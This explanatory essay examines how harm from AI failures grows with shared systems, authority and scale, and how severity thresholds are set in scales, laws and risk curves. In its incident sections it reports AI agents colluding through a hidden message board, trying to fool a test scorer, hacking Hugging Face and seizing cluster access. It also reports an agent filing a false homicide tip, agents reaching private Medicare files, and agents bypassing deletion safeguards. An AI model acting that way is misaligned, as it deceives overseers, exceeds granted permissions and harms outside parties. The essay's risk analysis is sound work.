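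Losing a job offer is not fatal, though Bommasani and colleagues cite research that links long unemployment to worse physical and mental health. Neither study followed the applicants' health or counted deaths. The same pattern would be far more dangerous in allocating home care or ranking patients for treatment, where a person wrongly turned away by one system may face the same system, or a very similar one, at the next provider.

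### Two crashes from one design

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear historical case of a shared fault that killed people, although it involved conventional automation rather than AI. Boeing equipped the aircraft with flight software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing dangerously high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

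On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings. These set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings set off the same software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed and killed 157 people.

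The two sensors failed separately, on different continents, but both aircraft ran software that could turn one bad sensor into a dive. The hospitals in the last row of the table would all fail on the same day, whereas each 737 MAX carried the same raised risk but would dive only if its own sensor failed. That left time to act on the first crash, which was evidence about every 737 MAX in service.

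The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, acted on it, but not strongly enough. In November 2018 it told airlines how pilots should respond to false readings. The following month it estimated that, unless the software was corrected, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March, after most other countries.

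Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had broken the rules by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors.

### Agents that made contact

Unlike aircraft, AI agents can pass their faults to one another, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had intended each to work in isolation.

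Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These counts are approximate, and the volume of material led the investigators to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

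The agents had much in common before they exchanged any messages. An unreleased research model produced most of the activity, so many of the agents were copies, and many were stuck on the same kind of task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Unable to succeed honestly, the agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack would not have helped them cheat, because OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

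Through the message board, agents then took on work they had not begun themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. OpenAI describes a different agent that noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real outside infrastructure, and paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

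The hospital formula assumes that sharing changes the spread of the failures but not their average. Communication of this kind breaks that assumption. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The communication therefore probably increased the expected harm as well as concentrating it.

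The consequences were serious for the companies involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that none of its customers' data was affected. No deaths were reported, and neither METR nor OpenAI describes any injury. Nothing in their accounts suggests that anyone was close to physical harm, so the incident was not a near miss in the sense used here either.

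OpenAI had several chances to stop it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that the run did not need to end. On 5 July, OpenAI took a shared internal service offline after the agents had overloaded it, and the later rebuild wiped an earlier version of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The clean-up had removed the messages and closed some of the routes, but the same models went back to the same impossible tasks.

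The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until the 20th. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats that week-long delay as one of the main findings. Hundreds of agents working in parallel can do a lot in a week. If they had been attacking a system that patients depended on, all the damage could have happened before anyone at OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

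### Is one shared system easier to fix?

A good argument for running the same software in every deployment is that engineers have to find a fault only once, and one correction reaches every copy. Waymo installed its school-bus update on every affected car in under two weeks. If ten companies had built those cars, each would have had to find its own faults, and some might not have looked. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a software update can't correct them all at once.

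Using several different systems also has drawbacks. Each one needs its own testing, and a hospital has to make them work together. The combination can even perform worse than the best single system. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option, so the mistaken answer often won the vote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for computer programs, where a majority vote among five versions from different models improved reliability less than half as much as independent versions would have.

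Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits from firms sharing a language model when they simulated a job market with real résumés. When twenty firms each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently, and 75% if they had all used one model. But when the researchers also simulated how applicants choose between offers, hired applicants got jobs they ranked higher if all the firms used one model. The firms did best when they all used recent, accurate models, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection of models.

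Accident researchers have long known this dilemma. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that centralising a system makes it simpler but ties its parts more tightly, so trouble spreads faster. Decentralising it loosens the ties but makes the whole harder to understand. On this view, no arrangement avoids both dangers.

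The argument for easy correction also assumes that somebody notices the fault and acts before it does its worst. Boeing did eventually correct MCAS throughout the fleet, but only after 346 people had died. A failure that strikes everywhere on the same day leaves no interval for a correction at all. And sharing can make a fault harder to notice, because a hospital whose software agrees with everyone else's has no reason to doubt it. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A vote threw that information away, but a disagreement between two systems could have prompted a person to check. (This is also why a safeguard should not share a model with the system it supervises.)

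Suppose the 1,000 hospitals are divided equally among ten suppliers whose systems fail independently, and each supplier's system fails at all of its hospitals at once in one year in 1,000. The average is still one hospital failure a year. The chance that some supplier fails rises to about 1% a year, but each such failure affects only 100 hospitals, and the chance that all 1,000 fail together practically disappears. Now suppose the smaller suppliers have less money for testing, so each system fails twice as often. Using ten suppliers then doubles the average to two hospital failures a year but removes the 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail together.

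That could be worthwhile if the other 900 hospitals can take in the urgent patients of the 100, and if a failure of all 1,000 would leave patients with nowhere to go. It would be a bad choice if each failure causes the same number of deaths wherever and whenever it happens, because then using ten suppliers only doubles the deaths. And if all ten suppliers have built on the same underlying model, the hospitals may have the extra failures and still face most of the risk of failing together.

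## How harm grows with what the system can affect

A single breach in a system that controls something vital may do more damage than a breach repeated across thousands of copies of a system that does not. How severe a single breach can be depends mainly on how much authority people give the system, how quickly its output takes effect, whether anyone can undo that effect, and how many people depend on what the system affects.

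In the formula H = N × r × q × s, high authority, fast action and irreversible effects mostly raise q, the chance that a breach causes a harmful event, because people have fewer opportunities to stop it. Dependence mostly raises s, the number of deaths per event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program controlling a power grid breaks a rule in one command in 10,000, that one in five of these breaches causes a blackout, and that each blackout kills 100 people. Each command then causes 0.002 deaths on average. The invented chatbot causes an average of one death per billion uses, so one grid command causes as many expected deaths as two million uses of the chatbot.

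### A chatbot answer, a medication order and a grid command

| | Chatbot answer | Medication order | Power-grid command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user decides whether to follow it | Hospital staff normally carry it out | Equipment carries it out automatically |
| Speed | As fast as the user acts, if at all | Minutes to hours | Often under a second |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until the user acts on it | Yes, until the patient takes the drug; afterwards only sometimes | Operators can restore power, but not the lives lost meanwhile |
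| Who depends on it | Usually one person | One patient, or many if the fault is in a standard order | A city or a whole region |

People may treat a chatbot's answer as authoritative even though it has no formal authority. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. So a system's authority depends on what people will do because of its output, as well as on what its permissions allow it to do directly.

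People can also trust ordinary software too much. In 2013 a doctor at a San Francisco hospital meant to order one antibiotic tablet for a 16-year-old. The ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the dose she entered came out as 38½ tablets. According to Robert Wachter, a physician at the hospital who later wrote about the case, the doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed an alert, and a robot packed the tablets. The nurse had doubts, but the barcode scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order, though it could not show that the order was right. The boy took them all and had a seizure, but survived.

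The effects of a mistake on a power grid can spread faster than people can respond. On 14 August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and the operators didn't realise that their power lines were failing. Once the failures began to spread beyond Ohio, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power within ten minutes. Epidemiologists later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone. No AI was involved, and the fault disabled alarms rather than issuing a wrong command. But the case shows how little time people may have to correct a mistake on a grid, and how many people depend on the grid.

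A mistake is easiest to contain when someone can notice and correct it before its effect becomes permanent. If staff take ten minutes to spot a wrong order, they can stop a drug due in an hour, but not a grid switch that opens at once. Delay can also do harm, because a patient with a severe infection needs antibiotics quickly, and grid equipment has to disconnect a damaged line faster than any person could. Slowing every system down would therefore prevent some deaths but cause others.

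### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation before anyone acted at sea, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

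The error started with real intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, so its conclusion appeared to have secret evidence behind it. (In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, it is the analyst who supplies this mixture.)

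The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This second use may have worked perfectly, but it made the error more dangerous. An officer might have questioned an answer on a chatbot's screen, but officers were used to trusting documents that looked like this one. Sending it across the military probably added to its authority, since each recipient could assume that someone else had checked it. The preparations may have done the same, because someone who joins an operation with aircraft already in the air has good reason to think the intelligence is sound.

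Nothing after the chatbot's answer added evidence about the cargo. The report format had the same weakness as the barcode scanner in San Francisco, because people took a document's proper form as a sign that its content was correct.

#### How much of the account is certain

The story rests on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four of them for the move towards intercepting the ship, but only two for the boarding party and the airborne planes. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN, so they add no confirmation. The repetition has also introduced errors. For example, the headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* says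 the ship carried nuclear arms, when the report mentioned only components.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke a rule. TechRadar notes that nothing is known about which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst realised the chatbot had made a mistake. Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use these tools. The failure was a breach if the analyst's unit required a second person to verify such findings and nobody did, and an error if no such requirement applied. Either way it was a near miss, because an armed boarding could easily have injured someone.

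It is harder to judge how close the false report came to causing harm. The late check could have been a routine review before every boarding, in which case a safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late, or it could have been one officer's hunch. These possibilities imply very different chances of stopping the next false report, and it is unclear from the public account which is correct.

One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious, but there was no war. The case shows that false intelligence about a Chinese ship can arise without a chatbot, and that a confrontation can end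 without escalating. But in 1993 the two governments had weeks to negotiate an inspection, while in 2026 an armed boarding seems to have been imminent, in the middle of another war.

AI could also make such errors more common by speeding up the work. Intelligence officials told CNN that rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several sources thought young analysts in particular were likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. One source said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, which is worrying but doesn't show how common they are. By the Pentagon's own count, more than 1.3 million defence personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months, though most of that use probably had nothing to do with targets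 or ships.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. There was no witness, and the model left the fields for a name and contact details blank. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them.

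The known effects were slight. The website's email system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems. Anthropic said this and the other incidents it disclosed had minimal impact. The other incidents included 20 visa applications that its agents submitted through a State Department website, all incomplete and none considered, according to The Insider.

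The police took the matter much more seriously and called Anthropic's delay in notifying them "unacceptable". According to their timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company shut down the automated process and added another validation step, but did not notify the police until 7 October, nine days later. That was 81 days after the tip was sent, which would have been too late to prevent any wasted work if the tip had reached a detective in July.

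Whether the model broke a rule depends on how one reads its instructions. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit "anything destructive". The company points out in its report, quoted by The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A false lead in a murder case could well count as destructive, because it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But the instruction was vague, and nobody seems to have foreseen that a random webpage might belong to the police.

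Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation fits the Philadelphia tip poorly, because nothing in the account suggests that the model was stuck or got around a barrier. It had access to a form and had been assigned to make up something to do.

The police have not explained why the spam filter caught the tip, so it may have been luck. Had the tip got through, a detective would still have had to find some support for the anonymous sighting before acting on it. In a statement quoted by Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*, the police said that "a tip is a lead to assess — not an established fact". The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship apparently began by assuming it was true.

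### Access to a Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This exposed private information, whereas the false tip put invented information into a public service.

The severity of such an act depends on what the files contain and what happens to them afterwards. Technical documents might matter very little, but patients' records would matter a great deal because a leaked diagnosis, unlike a stolen password, can't be changed. An agent that could also alter files might change someone's entitlement and leave that person unable to afford treatment. Even a correct backup would help only once somebody noticed the change. Both kinds of access are more serious at a national insurance scheme than at a single clinic because more people depend on it, but that doesn't show that anyone came to harm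 in this case.

OpenAI's agents have also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The Trump administration has since ordered AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents.

### Does the same tendency do more harm when the stakes are higher?

The known harm from the incidents on government websites was small, but the usual reason for taking them seriously is that the same behaviour could be disastrous elsewhere. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, make this argument about "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or operators intend. They observed coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. They argue that agents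 might in future scheme in military settings or critical infrastructure, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

They studied conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X as screenshots or links to the original chat. They identified 698 incidents in more than 183,000 of these transcripts, dated October 2025 to March 2026, counting only reports that scored at least five out of nine on their scale of evidence. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so more interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

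Increased use might explain much of the rest. The researchers did not know how many tasks agents performed each month, so they could not calculate a rate per task. The total of 698 also includes "scheming-related" behaviour that involves no concealment, such as openly disregarding an instruction. Screenshots can be faked, although links to the original conversations are much harder to forge.

Even so, the study is good evidence that agents ignore instructions and bypass safeguards outside the laboratory, sometimes causing real damage. The researchers found no catastrophic incident, but this is only mildly reassuring because an agent's misconduct on a classified military network would be unlikely to appear in a screenshot on X.

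The projection to military systems and infrastructure goes beyond this evidence. It combines two claims, that a given act does more damage where more depends on it and that agents will act the same way in those settings. The first is hard to dispute, since deleting a hospital's medication records is worse than deleting a professor's lecture notes. The study cannot establish the second, because it did not compare how often agents misbehaved at different levels of authority. Agents might misbehave less often in critical systems, since operators may test more carefully and grant narrower permissions. The researchers also accept that better training could make models less inclined to scheme. But the rate might instead rise, because agents with longer and more complicated tasks meet more obstacles.

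The cases of the ship and the Philadelphia tip are roughly comparable. In both, an AI system produced a false statement about a grave matter, and the statement entered a government channel. The tip ended up in a spam folder, and the police would have treated it as an unverified lead. Officers treated the finding about the ship as established intelligence, and aircraft took off in response. This difference fits the claim that harm grows with the trust people place in a system's output. But these are only two cases, they differ in many other ways, and both became known because they were alarming.

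The comparison also suggests that concentrating on scheming is too narrow. The analyst's chatbot apparently made an ordinary mistake that people treated as authoritative, and nobody has suggested that the chatbot was pursuing a goal of its own.

Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports Anthropic's warning that the same behaviours could do far more damage as models become more powerful. A model's ability is different from the authority people give it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, but even a much more capable one could only have filled in a tip form if it had stayed within the page. A capable agent may not stay there, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached production systems that nobody had authorised them to touch, so an agent's list of permissions can badly understate what it can affect.

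## How severity is graded when people die

People who keep databases of AI incidents, draft laws or write company safety policies have to decide how many deaths make an event severe, and their answers range from one to a million. The threshold they choose determines which risks developers have to plan for and which deaths officials hear about.

### Two scales

CSET, Hoffmann's research centre, has graded some of the incidents in the AI Incident Database on a scale that runs from negligible to critical. The definitions, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, use words such as "a small number" and "many" instead of figures. MIT FutureTech, a research group, put numbers on a five-level scale when it asked experts how much harm various AI risks might do by 2030. Both scales also cover other kinds of damage, such as financial loss. For physical harm they compare like this:

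| Level | CSET | MIT FutureTech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible: minor inconvenience | Negligible: minor injuries at most |
| 2 | Minor: limited damage, but not to people | Minor: moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 | Moderate: people injured, or nearly | Substantial: 1 to 99 deaths |
| 4 | Severe: a few people killed or gravely injured, or nearly | Severe: mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
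| 5 | Critical: many people killed, or nearly | Catastrophic: more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would be "severe" on CSET's scale and "substantial" on MIT's, where "severe" could mean 900,000 deaths. CSET grades a near miss by what almost happened, so the Waymo that passed a bus in Austin while a student was still in the road could count as severe. MIT's scale doesn't account for near misses, so the same event would be negligible.

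Two CSET annotators classified each of 100 incidents, and others reviewed the results. They rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and six severe, and found the severity of 16 unclear. That leaves at most one critical incident, so they rated no more than seven as severe or critical. Because they recorded deaths in eight incidents, they must have rated at least one fatal incident below severe or found its severity unclear.

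MIT's numbers remove some of this vagueness, but Level 4 alone covers everything from an airliner crash to a major war. Such wide levels may suit a forecast of what AI could do to the world, but they are much less useful for sorting actual incidents, because nearly all the fatal AI incidents known so far would fall in Level 3. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion, where Level 4 ends, and $100 billion, where Level 5 begins.

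### Letting language models do the grading

Incident databases now receive more reports than people can read carefully, so MIT's AI Incident Tracker has a language model rate each incident in the AI Incident Database, including its severity for ten types of harm. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well this works. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on joint answers. Eight models classified the same incidents.

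MIT measured agreement on severity with a score that penalises large differences more than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two people scored only 0.31 against each other, which conventionally counts as "fair". Several models agreed with the pair's joint answer at least that well. The models did much worse at judging which risk tier of the EU's AI Act an incident belonged to. The people scored 0.56 on that question, while four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. After MIT rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human score on every classification.

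Matching the human score is a weak test when people agree this little. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT scored them against an answer that two people had discussed and corrected, but scored each person against the other's uncorrected first attempt. MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study, with some incidents set aside for checking.

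When MIT repeated the question, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model. A consistent grader can make the same mistake repeatedly, but it is still useful for following trends because its errors are less likely to change from year to year. The rating of any single incident deserves little trust. When people die, the number killed is usually more informative than the severity level a person or model assigned.

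### Thresholds in law and company policy

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the largest of these developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident", and the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the definition in full. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) lists the dangerous abilities the company tracks in its models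 and defines the "severe harm" it wants to prevent.

| Rule and term | Deaths or injuries | Money | Must the harm come from a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, not counting a fall in the value of shares | Yes |
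| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No figure, only "serious harm to property or the environment" | One incident is enough, and the definition has no rule for adding several together |
| Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated, but OpenAI tracks only risks whose harm would be immediate or beyond remedy |

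The EU's threshold is the lowest because it determines which events a company has to report after they happen, while the others mainly determine which dangers a developer should prepare for. A low threshold can still be hard to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many of the terms in its definition vague or undefined. "Serious harm to a person's health" is harder to recognise than a death.

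The two American laws cover a model's conduct only when the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. They would probably not cover a chatbot that encourages suicidal users, however many of them died.

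Nobody seems to have chosen the sums of money to match the numbers of deaths. The American laws set $1 billion against 50 people, or $20 million per person. The boundary between MIT's Levels 3 and 4 is 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. OpenAI's figures work out to roughly $100 million per death. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $14 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

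Google DeepMind's researchers define severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). A fatal crash by a self-driving car is not severe by this definition, because ordinary cars kill people regularly. The reviewers reasonably objected that nobody can check a claim about severe harm without knowing what the term means. For their review, they defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

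### Sixty deaths at once, or 600 one at a time

Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's equipment escapes its operator's control and switches off the ventilators. If 60 patients die in one night, the harm exceeds the threshold in California and New York. Now suppose the same fault occurs 600 separate times in a year, in copies of the agent at hospitals across the country, and kills one patient each time. Ten times as many people die, but no single incident comes near the threshold.

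A lawyer could argue that 600 deaths from one fault are a single incident, since SB 53 does not define the term. An earlier draft would have made that argument easier. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes it as covering harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 people. The legislature lowered the number to 50 but dropped the words that might have let someone add the deaths together. (New York's bill also started at 100, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.)

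Regulators would still get some notice of the 600 deaths. SB 53 has a separate category, the "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures at least one person. The developer would have to report each death it knew about. In the EU, each death would be a serious incident if the Act covered the system. But an official who received 600 reports of one death each would have to notice that they had the same cause. Because the catastrophic-risk threshold governs planning, a developer could also foresee all 600 deaths and still leave them out of its catastrophic-risk plan.

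### Adding incidents together

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a way to catch such patterns. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. One is whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period. If it does, they assess the whole group as one. The 600 ventilator deaths would then be assessed together, well above MIT's Level 3 limit of 99. The idea comes from the EU's rules for financial firms, which require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

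The researchers applied the criteria by hand to ten real incidents or groups of incidents and escalated five. In one, users had got xAI's Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image on its own might reach Level 2 or 3 in severity, but the researchers put the millions of images together at Level 4 or 5.

The researchers also considered psychological harm from chatbots, citing about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. (The earlier figure of 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent suggests that this is too low.) This case also went forward once they had grouped the conversations, but the paper is inconsistent about why. It attributes the decision to the severity criterion, which requires Level 4, yet it also reports that neither the images nor the psychological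 harm reached Level 4 in any category of harm. Both reached Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining them. The researchers therefore seem to have relied partly on their own judgement where the criteria were supposed to decide.

Distress and emotional dependence do not fit scales built around injuries, deaths and money. Gomez and colleagues also see a problem with treating harm as a series of events. Psychological harm from chatbots happens all the time in many countries, so a rule based on events either triggers constantly, and people learn to ignore it, or never triggers. They suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and sounding an alarm when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

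A monitor that looks only for changes in the rate of deaths would probably catch a bad update, such as the one that allegedly made ChatGPT more submissive in April 2025. However, this approach depends on the normal rate being acceptable. If a chatbot contributed to 600 deaths every year, the monitor would not raise an alarm. It would also need a fixed upper limit, and somebody would have to decide how many deaths that limit allows.

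### How often is too often?

Engineers who assess the risks of chemical plants and dams often use an F-N curve, which plots the average number of events per year that kill N or more people (F) against N. An accident that kills 60 people counts towards the frequency for 10 or more deaths and for 50 or more, but not for 100 or more, so the curve never rises as N increases. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the value by ten.

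A regulator can draw a line on the same graph and treat any risk above it as intolerable. The line usually has the form

F = C / Nᵃ

where C sets how strict the line is overall and a sets how much stricter it becomes for larger disasters. If a is 1, ten times as many deaths require a frequency ten times lower. If a is 2, they require a frequency 100 times lower.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), advised treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. With a = 1, the line through that point has C = 50/5,000 = 0.01 and allows 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years and 100 or more once in 10,000. The Netherlands has used a = 2 for hazardous installations, allowing 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 or more once in 10 million.

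The effect of the slope alone is clear from comparing the British line with a steeper one that also allows 10 deaths once in 1,000 years, which makes the steeper line's C equal to 0.1. Both lines can be applied to the 1,000 hospitals that buy software for booking urgent scans, assuming that each hospital's failure kills one patient. The hospitals can fail independently, share ten suppliers or share one supplier. Each arrangement causes one death a year on average.

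| Arrangement | What happens | Tenfold line (a = 1) allows it | Hundredfold line (a = 2) allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 death, once a year | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |
| Ten suppliers | 100 deaths, once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| One supplier | 1,000 deaths, once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |

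By the tenfold line, every arrangement is 100 times too frequent. That is because the line allows an average of one death a century whatever the size of the event, and each arrangement causes one a year. The hundredfold line separates them sharply. Independent failures are ten times too frequent, ten suppliers 1,000 times and a single supplier 10,000 times. (The British figure applies to one industrial site, so it cannot show that a national booking system is intolerable. Only the comparison between the rows matters here.)

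Unlike the single-incident threshold in SB 53, an F-N curve can count deaths that happen one at a time, if its line extends down to one death. The Dutch line starts at ten, and a separate limit on the risk to any one person covers smaller accidents. That makes sense for a chemical plant, where the same few neighbours bear most of the risk, but it could fail badly for a chatbot. If a chatbot with 900 million users caused 600 deaths a year, the average user's annual risk would be one in 1.5 million, below the one in a million that the Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable. So 600 deaths a year could pass both tests, even though users in a crisis would face a far higher risk than the average.

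### Is one disaster worse than the same deaths spread out?

The choice between the two slopes depends on whether 1,000 deaths in one event are worse than 1,000 separate ones.

A disaster often does damage that the death toll leaves out. It can destroy a town's institutions and leave survivors with no neighbours able to help them. It can also frighten the public away from a technology that saves lives. When deaths happen separately, there is time to correct the fault between them. Estimates of very rare events are also unreliable, because nobody can check from experience whether something happens once in 10 million years. A stricter limit provides a margin for error.

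The case is stronger still for an event that killed everyone, because it would also prevent all future lives and leave nobody to recover. No number of separate deaths would do this if the population survived. MIT's Level 5 groups extinction with an event that kills just over a million people, though on this view the two are very different.

The argument against giving disasters extra weight is that each person who dies loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. The extra weight means accepting more deaths overall to avoid disasters. The hundredfold line would favour ten suppliers over one even if that doubled the deaths, and the families of the additional victims could fairly object. The extra weight may also reflect the attention that disasters receive more than the harm they do. This can lead to definitions like DeepMind's, which excludes a harm from the severe category because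 it happens regularly.

Fairness can conflict with avoiding disasters too, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one policy is certain to kill one person and spare another, while a second policy gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies cause one death on average, and most people would find the second fairer. But the second carries a 25% chance that both people die, so anyone who gives extra weight to multiple deaths has a reason to choose the first.

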